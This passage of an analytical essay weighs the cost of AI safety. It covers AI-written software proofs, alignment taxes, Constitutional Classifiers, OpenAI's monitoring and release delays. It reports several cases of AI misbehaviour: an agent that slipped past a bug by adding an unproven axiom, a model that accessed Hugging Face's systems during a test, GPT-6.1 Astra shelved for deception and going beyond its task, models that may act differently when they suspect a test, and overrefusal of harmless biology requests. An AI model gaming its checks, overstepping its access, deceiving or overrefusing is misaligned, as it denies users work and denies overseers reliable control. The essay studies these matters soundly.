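In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that verification no longer requires years of expert effort. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). This is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but line count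 is a poor measure of what a proof achieves.

The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to try to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that the test program would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. In doing so, it found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. In some cases Claude fixed the bugs first, so the proof applies to the corrected code.

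The guarantee is only that each of 239 test programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. It assumes a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, and the test programs do only one thing at a time. A library could return the wrong answer without crashing and still pass.

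The seL4 proof also rules out wrong answers, at least where the specification is right. The two projects therefore proved different things, so we cannot calculate a saving by dividing 20 person-years by 123 libraries. The new proofs are stronger in one respect, because they cover the compiled code that the processor runs, whereas the 2009 proof assumed that the compiler had translated the C code correctly. The seL4 team later spent about 2 person-years removing that assumption.

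### A second kernel

A better comparison is a proof for xv6, a small teaching operating system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its 6,657-line kernel in 102 days with the help of Claude. If both worked on it full time and had no other help, that is less than 7 person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4 and the 6 person-years its team expected a repeat to take. This estimate excludes the cost of running the AI and the earlier work of building the proof checker, logic and processor model that the project used.

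| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Main result | The kernel always follows its full specification | The kernel never breaks its internal rules, and several commands print only what they should |
| Harder features covered | Every call to the kernel finishes | Several processor cores at once, power failures, compiled code |
| Not covered | Compiler, start-up code, hardware | Whether programs keep making progress, leaks between programs |

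The two jobs differ in more than difficulty. But xv6 is similar in size to seL4, and it was not designed for verification, which usually makes software harder to prove correct. Human effort probably fell a lot, even after allowing for the differences.

People still did much of the thinking. The researchers' instructions to the AI were about three times as long as their paper. The researchers found the agents good at proofs but poor at choosing the concepts that keep a proof manageable. When verifying the file system, for example, an agent tried to reason about the raw contents of the disk until the researchers made it use the ideas of a file and a directory. Several times an agent spent days adding intermediate results without getting closer to the goal. The researchers discarded the work and started again with clearer instructions, and three parts of the proof took three attempts.

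One agent missed a bug in the kernel and got past it by changing the code and adding an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. An added axiom can let a proof pass the checker while assuming what it was supposed to show. The researchers' automatic checks expose this shortcut by listing every axiom that the main theorem relies on.

Zeldovich also co-wrote the Anthropic report, so the two results are not fully independent. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 announced a separate result eight days after Anthropic's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering everything a Linux program does on the type of processor found in most PCs and servers. This team also combined AI models with expert guidance.

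### Why the cost fell

Rocq, which checked both the library proofs and the xv6 proof, had already checked a proof of the four-colour theorem and a verified compiler in 2005, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The change since then is that general AI models have learned to write the proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a verification specialist's surprise that Claude Code, a tool for ordinary programming, could complete many complex proof steps, although it still needed an expert as "project manager". In pure mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, while mathematicians had been working on one since 2024.

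AI models suit this work because the checker catches their mistakes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that a model can write nonsense without harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Few other kinds of assurance have such a cheap and dependable test. For example, a crash-test engineer cannot test a thousand designs at almost no cost and keep the one that passes.

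A learning curve for formal verification would not have predicted this fall. The seL4 team, based on experience and reusable tools, forecast a fall from 20 person-years to 6. Most of the further fall came from AI that companies had developed for other purposes, so ordering more verified kernels in 2009 would probably not have made it happen much sooner. Sustained research did matter, because AI-written proofs would be of little use without the checkers and processor models that specialists had spent decades building. This gives Rosenblatt's argument some support, but the specialists' work produced its full benefit only after AI arrived from outside their field.

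AI has also increased the need for proofs. Anthropic notes that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, so the usual defences are no longer enough. Developers may spend more on verification in total even though each proof costs less.

### The cost of deciding what to prove

Writing the first version of seL4's specification took 4 person-months, less than 2% of the effort that went into the proof. If the proof had taken 6 person-months instead of 20 person-years, the specification would have made up 40% of the total. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that, in their work at a verification company, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions as proofs take less effort. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* likewise found that the definitions people must check themselves were harder to write than the proofs.

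Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries partly because they avoided most of this work. The requirement not to crash is the same for every library, and the fuzz tests already existed. They also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard, but there too someone else had written the requirements years earlier.

If a specification contains a mistake, software proved to match it will contain the same mistake. Klein and colleagues conceded that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the kernel has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They replied that the specification is a third as long as the code and easier to understand, so people are more likely to spot an error in it. Bugs can also lie outside the part that the proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes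 105 million test runs of a verified program, which found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs outside it.

These problems are much worse for AI behaviour. "Never reads outside the list" refers only to numbers inside the computer, but "does what the user intends" depends on a person's wishes, which may be vague or contradictory, and "causes no harm" depends on what happens in the world after the AI has answered. To prove either of these, researchers would first need a realistic model of the people and surroundings involved and an exact mathematical definition of the property, which would require solving a large part of the alignment problem.

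The structure of AI models is another obstacle. The seL4 team could divide its proof among separate functions, each with a stated purpose. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody has written down what each one is for.

Verification may help more with the ordinary software around an AI system. The xv6 kernel can run an untrusted program in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks the program from opening or deleting files. The proof shows that the program cannot damage the kernel, whatever its code does, and can alter only files that were already open to it. If the program were an AI agent, that guarantee would not depend on the agent's goals. But the guarantee does not cover what the program displays on the screen, so an AI could still deceive the person reading it.

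## What alignment and safeguards have cost AI developers

Developers can't yet prove that an AI model will do what its users intend, so they train it to behave well, filter its answers, monitor its actions and test it before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed some of the resulting burdens, measured in points lost on a test, extra computing and weeks of delay. These roughly match Jan Leike's three alignment taxes (lost performance, development cost and time to deployment), and they have not all changed in the same direction.

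### InstructGPT and the negative tax

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, is the usual evidence that alignment can pay for itself. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a language model that could continue a piece of text but was poor at following instructions. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and compared answers the model had produced. OpenAI then trained the model to give the kind of answer the contractors preferred.

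Training GPT-3 to follow instructions took far less computing than training the original model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports the amounts in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training it further on examples written by contractors took 4.9, and the final version, which also used their preferences, took 60, or 1.6% of the GPT-3 figure.

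People cost more than computing did. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that the total cost of developing InstructGPT, including staff and contractors, was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's. He called the guess "pretty rough", but it is the closest figure to a spending share in either company's accounts. OpenAI also economised on checking by using only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

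The resulting model was much better for customers than GPT-3. Human raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The training lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

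That is a negative alignment tax for helpfulness, but it is little evidence of how the model behaves when someone tries to get it to do harm. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. OpenAI had trained the model to follow instructions, and it followed harmful ones too, which the paper describes as perhaps the model's greatest limitation.

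The size of the tax also depends on which model the aligned one is compared with. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than the raw model from which OpenAI made it. But a rival that wanted to skip alignment would still train its model to be helpful, and would leave out only the training to avoid harm. One reader made this objection in the comments, and doubted that leaving out harmlessness training would make the model any less capable. Compared with a model trained only to be helpful, the tax is probably positive, because refusing some requests makes a product less useful to the people making those requests.

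Another reader objected that the essay leaves out opportunity cost, since alignment still has a cost if a company could have improved its product more by spending the same money elsewhere. The reply in the essay was that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities. That is plausible for InstructGPT, since OpenAI found that training on human feedback improved the model more for users than making it 100 times larger.

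### Rosenblatt's ten examples

Rosenblatt cites ten research papers for his claim of a negative tax. To support it, a paper would need to show that a model behaves better under pressure and is at least as capable as the version a competitor would sell. Judging by his own summaries, none of the ten shows both.

Five of them improved accuracy. Three trained or prompted models to check their reasoning in mathematics or common-sense questions, one reduced factual errors in answers based on retrieved documents, and one had a model repeatedly revise its plans. Any developer would adopt such methods to sell a better product, whatever it thought about safety, though accurate answers are also part of doing what the user wants.

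Three more are useful tools whose effect on safety depends on how people use them. One is a small model that criticises the answers of larger ones. Another steers a model's output by adjusting its internal activity, and the third balances several goals at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Rosenblatt reports that the third did better than other alignment methods, but this result doesn't show how it compares with an unaligned model.

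The ninth, a small add-on model called Aligner, comes closest. It made another model's answers more helpful, harmless and honest by correcting them. It has to run on every answer it corrects, which adds computation.

The tenth paper is evidence of a positive tax. Its method averages a model's parameters from before and after alignment training, which Rosenblatt describes as keeping the loss of knowledge minimal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the same work and concludes that such methods reduce the loss but leave a slight one. This supports the other half of Rosenblatt's argument, that research can shrink the tax.

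His list therefore resembles the evidence on guided bombs more than the evidence on scrubbers, because AI customers want accuracy for its own sake. The harder cases are requirements that customers don't value, or that they want to get round.

### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, became widespread in early 2025. Researchers soon found that safety training could damage the reasoning ability that made them valuable. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three open models, each with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. They used two sets of responses, SafeChain, which contained long reasoning, and DirectRefusal, which contained a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal.

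The table shows each model's score on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

| Model | Safety training | Science questions correct | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
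| | SafeChain | 54.6% | 42.1% |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| LIMO-32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.9% | 1.2% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered each model's score by about 15 to 23 points. For the first model, Huang and colleagues also averaged the science score with scores on two mathematics tests. That average fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal, below the 40.8% the model had scored before reasoning training. LIMO-32B lost eight points with SafeChain without becoming any safer.

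The safety training cost almost nothing, since it took only about 10 minutes on eight high-end chips with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain. But the model lost up to half of its reasoning score, so counting only development cost would greatly understate the alignment tax.

These results probably overstate how much ability a large company's model would lose. Huang and colleagues used a deliberately simple method, in which safety training came last and contained only harmful questions, so it did not reward the model for keeping its other skills. OpenAI had already dealt with a similar problem in InstructGPT by mixing in text from the model's earlier training. One of the mathematics tests also has only 30 questions, so a few answers can move the average noticeably. The SafeChain paper had reported that training on its data improved reasoning on some tests.

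Still, the results are evidence against the hope that larger models avoid the alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost ability in alignment training, while larger ones gained ability. Huang and colleagues' models were three times that size and still lost ability, though the training was different. The essay also cites OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which was more capable than its predecessor and four times better on a difficult test of resistance to misuse. But reasoning doesn't automatically make a model safer. Before any safety training, the reasoning models in the table gave harmful answers two to four times as often as the ordinary model they came from, which did so 16.7% of the time.

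Researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. The SafeChain examples came from a relative of the DeepSeek model and lowered that model's score by only one point, so Huang and colleagues suspected that safety examples do less damage when they resemble text the model would write itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other approaches, such as filtering the safety examples for quality or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²*, from November 2026, first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, then rewards answers that a program can check.

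This work suggests that developers can lower the tax, but it doesn't show how the tax has changed over time. The papers use different models and tests, and nobody has repeated the 2025 measurement each year at a fixed level of safety.

Models also lose performance when they refuse harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Anthropic models screened biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused a similar share of the toxins (76%) but only 7% of the harmless sequences. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing in either group. A biologist would therefore have had far more harmless requests refused by Sonnet than by Opus, for roughly the same degree of caution.

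Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways.

### A filter that became much cheaper

The clearest fall in cost is for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that read conversations with Claude and block those in which someone appears to be getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

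An early prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers worked well but refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing to be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the improved version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the share of harmless conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the January 2026 successor added roughly 1% to the computing needed and had a refusal rate of 0.05%.

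The 23.7% increase in computing was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 1% increase was for Claude Opus 4. The same filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a better comparison by setting the computing used by the older type of system at 100. A serious breach here means an attack that drew detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

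| System | Computing cost | Serious breaches per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older type | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The figures for the fall in added computation agree. The table gives a 96.5% reduction, which would bring the original 23.7% down to 0.8%, close to Anthropic's "roughly 1%". The size of the fall in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% it measured for the original system in 2025 to 0.05%. But in the 2026 comparison, the older type of system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final version also refused slightly more often than the two-stage system before it.

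Protection did not get worse as the cost fell, and it probably improved. The final system had one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, we would expect 3.7 breaches, and the chance of one or none would be about 12%. The test questions and the prizes for finding a breach also changed between rounds, so the size of any improvement is uncertain.

The cost rose before it fell, as it did for scrubbers. A filter that read the question and answer together was harder to bypass but 50% more expensive. Anthropic then added a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, which screened all traffic and passed only about 10% of it to the larger one. Together with newer underlying models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The updated larger classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, so much of the saving came from general progress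 in AI.

The last step replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a formula that reuses numbers the AI model has already computed while writing its answer:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of those internal numbers, w and b are values set in training, and σ converts the result into a probability, p, that the conversation is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations for each word or part of a word. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a full classifier, and the decision then depends on both.

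Carmakers made a similar saving when they used the anti-lock brakes' wheel-speed sensors to detect soft tyres instead of adding a sensor to each wheel. In both cases, the product already contained most of what the engineers needed. Anthropic's 96% reduction came from a series of redesigns over about a year, so there is no reason to expect another fall of that size the next year. The overhead is also already near 1%, which leaves little to save.

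An average refusal rate also hides differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first generation, found that the filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in an easier chemistry set and 26% in a harder set. Most users would hardly have noticed the filter, but it might have exasperated a professional chemist. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so cutting refusals for specialists may require some of the computing that the redesign saved. Cunningham and colleagues also found that probes flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

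Testing the filters still took a lot of work. Testers made about 1.7 million attempts to get past the four systems in the table, and they spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version. The cash cost of this testing can be modest. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes after a public test in February 2025, in which participants spent about 3,700 hours. But each new design needed its own round of tests.

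### Monitoring that became more expensive

OpenAI uses similar techniques for a much larger job and pays far more. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded to what it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident by extending the monitoring of its own models during research.

Under the new arrangement described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors similar to Anthropic's probes check the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and its use of tools. If these systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish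 within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors, although this varies a lot between tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster. That is too high, because an extra 20% is a sixth of the combined total, and OpenAI does not monitor everything the cluster does. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

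The 20% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 1%. Anthropic's filter checks customer conversations for one kind of dangerous request, while OpenAI's monitors check long tasks, in which the model can use software tools, for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to disable safeguards. Simple detectors can dismiss most ordinary conversations with little computation, but judging whether the model had permission to take an action may require reading everything that led up to it.

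OpenAI has also extended the monitoring, which used to mainly cover the activities it considered most dangerous. By August 2026 it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at or above a certain level of ability. For its new Astra model, it monitored every use of tools. Total spending on car safety rose similarly, because manufacturers fitted each device to more cars even as the device got cheaper.

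The rules get stricter as models improve. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, names Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore had to pay for safeguards that no weaker model had needed, much as air forces paid more for each generation of fighter.

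Leike noted that most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the size of the model, so the same work on a model that cost ten times as much would have fallen from 5–20% of the total to 0.5–2%. He expected companies to spend more on alignment instead, because an expensive model justifies a larger alignment team. OpenAI's recent statements fit that expectation, but they don't include staff numbers or safety's share of total spending, so we can't tell whether safety spending has grown faster than the rest of the budget. OpenAI also gives no figure for the "great cost and delays to frontier research" that it attributes to the new security standards.

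### Delays to training and release

Time to deployment fell at first. OpenAI's alignment process for GPT-3 took about nine months, by Leike's account, and the company later cut this to three.

In 2026, safety work began to delay both training and releases. OpenAI announced two of the delays in its August statement. A third came in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the others in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

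| Developer | What it delayed | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | To secure research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date in August | To gather more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled before its planned October release | Deception and exceeding its instructions |
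| Anthropic | Pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | To improve security and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | To prevent misuse |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for research on capabilities | 14 days | An experiment in slowing down |

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back.

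Not all of this loss is an alignment tax. Customers who want a model to work unsupervised also want it to tell the truth and stay within its task, so OpenAI might have held this one back for commercial reasons anyway. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). Customers so waited only about a month longer than planned for a new version, though OpenAI had also paid to train a model it did not release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

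Neither company has put a dollar figure on its delays, and the cost depends heavily on whether later models are delayed too. Suppose a model sells well for six months until its successor arrives. If safety work delays its release by six weeks but the successor arrives on the original date, the company loses almost a quarter of the model's selling time. If the successor is also six weeks late, the model keeps its full six months, and the company earns the income later instead of losing it. A rival that doesn't wait can also take customers in the meantime.

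That pressure could lead a company to cut the tax by lowering its standards. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). A fall in cost achieved this way would not show that anyone had learned to make AI safer more cheaply. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Such a limit would be a performance tax that better engineering could not reduce, since its purpose would be to give up some capability.

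### The cost of knowing whether a model is safe

Assurance is becoming a larger and more regular part of the work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The eventual aim is a safety case, a complete argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer would have to update this argument for every major run, so the cost would recur even if the safeguards stayed the same.

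Both companies have also let outside evaluators in. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors and sets rules for a secure on-site workplace, disputes and conflicts of interest. Neither announcement gives a cost. A few visiting experts probably cost little for companies of this size, and the greater expense may be the time of the employees who answer their questions and act on their findings.

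Tests are also becoming harder to interpret, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, when it tested a pre-release version, the model considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

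Testing could cost much more if models behave better when they suspect a test. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of tasks. If the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, about 300 tests without a failure are enough. But if it suspects a test in 96% of cases, and always behaves well when it does, only 4% of the tests are informative and the developer needs about 7,500. A model may suspect a test without acting differently, which would make the extra tests unnecessary. But the tests that don't make it suspicious may be unusually simple, and then even 7,500 would not be enough.

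An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a car in a crash test cannot do. Developers can make their tests more realistic or examine a model's internal activity for signs of this. Both take skilled work, and a more capable model may require new methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching its actions and answers alone. This is one of the cheaper methods, but it works only while the written reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing.

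## Which conditions went with falling costs

The eight engineering cases fill eleven rows of this table because missile guidance, scrubbers and nuclear power each include two histories with different outcomes.

| Case | Requirement | Did it stay fixed? | Units | When a failure showed | Main source of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb kits, 1968–72 | Half of bombs within 25 feet | Yes, once tests had shown what was possible | Over 2,000 a month by 1972 | On the test drop | Cheaper materials, mass production | Price down 84% |
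| JDAM kits, 1997–2017 | Half of bombs within 13 metres in bad weather | Mostly, but jamming protection came later | 308,000 | On the test drop | Competition before production | Price 65% below the early estimate, then down only 13% in 20 years |
| MX guidance unit, 1984–88 | Accuracy without outside signals | Yes | 195 ordered | After delivery | Probably a second supplier | Price down 35%, to $4.8 million |
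| Excalibur shells, 2007–12 | Satellite guidance in an artillery shell | Broadly | 6,905 planned, down from 30,000 | On firing | Cancelled orders, then a redesign | Production cost doubled, then fell |
| Integrated circuits, 1963–68 | At least ten times the reliability of older parts | Yes | 236 million | At once for a dead chip, much later for a rare fault | Higher yield, mass production | Price down about 88% |
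| Scrubbers, 1976–95 | Remove 90% of sulphur dioxide | Yes in the cost estimates, but laws got stricter | About 100 plants in the first 10–15 years | In full-scale service | Better chemistry, materials and design | Cost down 11% per doubling, after an early rise |
| Carbon capture, past 40 years | Remove about 90% of carbon dioxide | Yes | Equivalent of about 16 plants | In full-scale service | Little built | No recorded fall |
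| Driver's airbags, 1987–2007 | Protect the driver in a crash | No | 240 million | In a crash test, or years later on the road | Lighter designs | Cost down about 9% per doubling |
| American reactors, 1960s–80s | Cool and contain the reactor in an accident | No, rules changed during construction | 107 plants | After years | Slower work, redesign, supervision | Cost up 115% per doubling |
| South Korean reactors, from 1972 | The same | One standard design from 1984 | 28 | After years | Repetition | Cost down 11–13% per doubling |
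| Proofs of software, 2009–26 | Code keeps to stated rules | Yes, until the code changes | Two kernels | Almost at once | General AI models | From 20 person-years to under 7 person-months, for a somewhat different job |

Some of these results are prices and others are costs, so they are only roughly comparable.

### Fixed requirements and long production runs

Changing a requirement raised costs most when work had already begun, as at many American nuclear plants. Yeh and Rubin (2011), in *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models*, cite a study of American reactors that found individual builders learned a lot from experience, while new regulations pushed costs up.

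Costs could also fall without a fixed requirement. The cost of removing 90% of a plant's sulphur dioxide fell while governments were tightening their limits. And a fixed requirement did not guarantee low costs. The requirement for the MX missile's guidance unit barely changed, yet the unit still cost millions. French reactors did not get cheaper under stable safety rules either, but the state utility kept changing their design.

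Making many identical units seems to matter more. Chips and laser kits were made this way, while the MX unit, Excalibur and carbon capture were not. But JDAM kits were also made in large numbers, and their price, at least, fell slowly as production grew. Airbags also got cheaper slowly, though far more of them were made.

The cost savings from a long production run can shrink or reverse. Yeh and Rubin describe an analysis of nine fighter aircraft in which the learning curve began to flatten after about 125 units. They also report that the unit cost of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner fell as production grew from 1972 to 1975, then rose after Lockheed cut production and laid off experienced workers. A simple learning curve cannot represent this loss of skills because it is based on total past production, which never falls.

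Adding the rate of production to the curve does not reliably solve this. *Production Rates Really Matter* (Johnstone 2017) discusses a study in which cumulative production alone explained an average of 79% of the variation in cost, and production and rate together explained 97%. In four cases, however, the combined equation implied that faster production made each unit more expensive. That can happen when a factory is overstretched, or when the two variables move together so closely that their separate effects are estimated wrongly, and a close fit does not show which is the cause.

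### Quick tests and separate parts

Costs fell most steeply for laser kits, chips and proofs, where engineers could find many of their mistakes quickly because a bomb missed, a chip failed at the factory, or a proof checker rejected a step. Reactor builders wait years for comparable evidence. Quick tests did not guarantee such a drop, since JDAM had them too, and scrubber costs fell without them. Tests can also miss serious dangers, as when airbags passed crash tests but some later killed children on the road.

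Quick testing helps most when engineers can change one part without disturbing the others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models this effect mathematically. In the model, a technology consists of components, each with its own cost. An engineer picks a component at random and replaces it, along with every component that depends on it. The replacements have random costs, and the engineer keeps them only if they cost less in total than the old components.

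Take a product with two parts, and suppose that a new design for either part is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $100. Both parts now cost $20. If they are separate, a new design for one of them has a 20% chance of being cheaper. If they are linked, the engineer has to replace both, and the new pair must cost less than $40 in total. The chance of that is

(40² ÷ 2) ÷ 100² = 8%

The numerator is the area of a triangle containing all pairs that cost less than $40, and the denominator is the area of a square containing all possible pairs.

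| Current cost of each part | Chance of an improvement: separate | Chance of an improvement: linked | Average saving per attempt: separate | Average saving per attempt: linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | 8% | $2.00 | $1.07 |
| $10 | 10% | 2% | $0.50 | $0.13 |
| $5 | 5% | 0.5% | $0.13 | $0.02 |

Progress slows in both designs because a cheap part is harder to beat, but it slows much faster when the parts are linked. Over many attempts, the cost follows a curve of the same form as Wright's law, with the exponent

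α = 1/(γ·d)

Here d is the number of components that have to change together, and γ measures how hard it is to improve one component. In the example γ is 1, so each doubling of the number of attempts eventually cuts the cost by 50% if the parts are separate and by 29% if two are linked. With three linked parts the cut is 21%, close to the rate for Wright's aeroplanes. The total number of components doesn't affect this long-run rate.

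In most real products, components differ in how many other components they are linked to. McNerney and colleagues show that the slowest-improving component comes to dominate the cost and determines how fast the whole product improves. If there is only one such component, the cost stays level for long periods and then drops suddenly.

The model fits the contrast between bolt-on equipment, such as guidance kits and scrubbers, and a nuclear plant. The AP1000's cooling gap, for example, forced engineers to redesign the steel shell. However, engineers in the model reject every change that raises the total cost, so it can explain slow progress but not rising costs. It also assumes that they search at random and never redesign the links. It counts attempts at improvement, which nobody records, so anyone applying it has to use production or research spending instead.

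Separate parts are not always cheaper, either. The MX guidance unit was self-contained but not cheap, while carmakers' software for detecting soft tyres and Anthropic's probes both saved money by sharing parts with the rest of the product. Sharing can produce a large one-time saving, but it makes the feature depend on the rest of the product, which may make later changes harder.

### Complexity and customization

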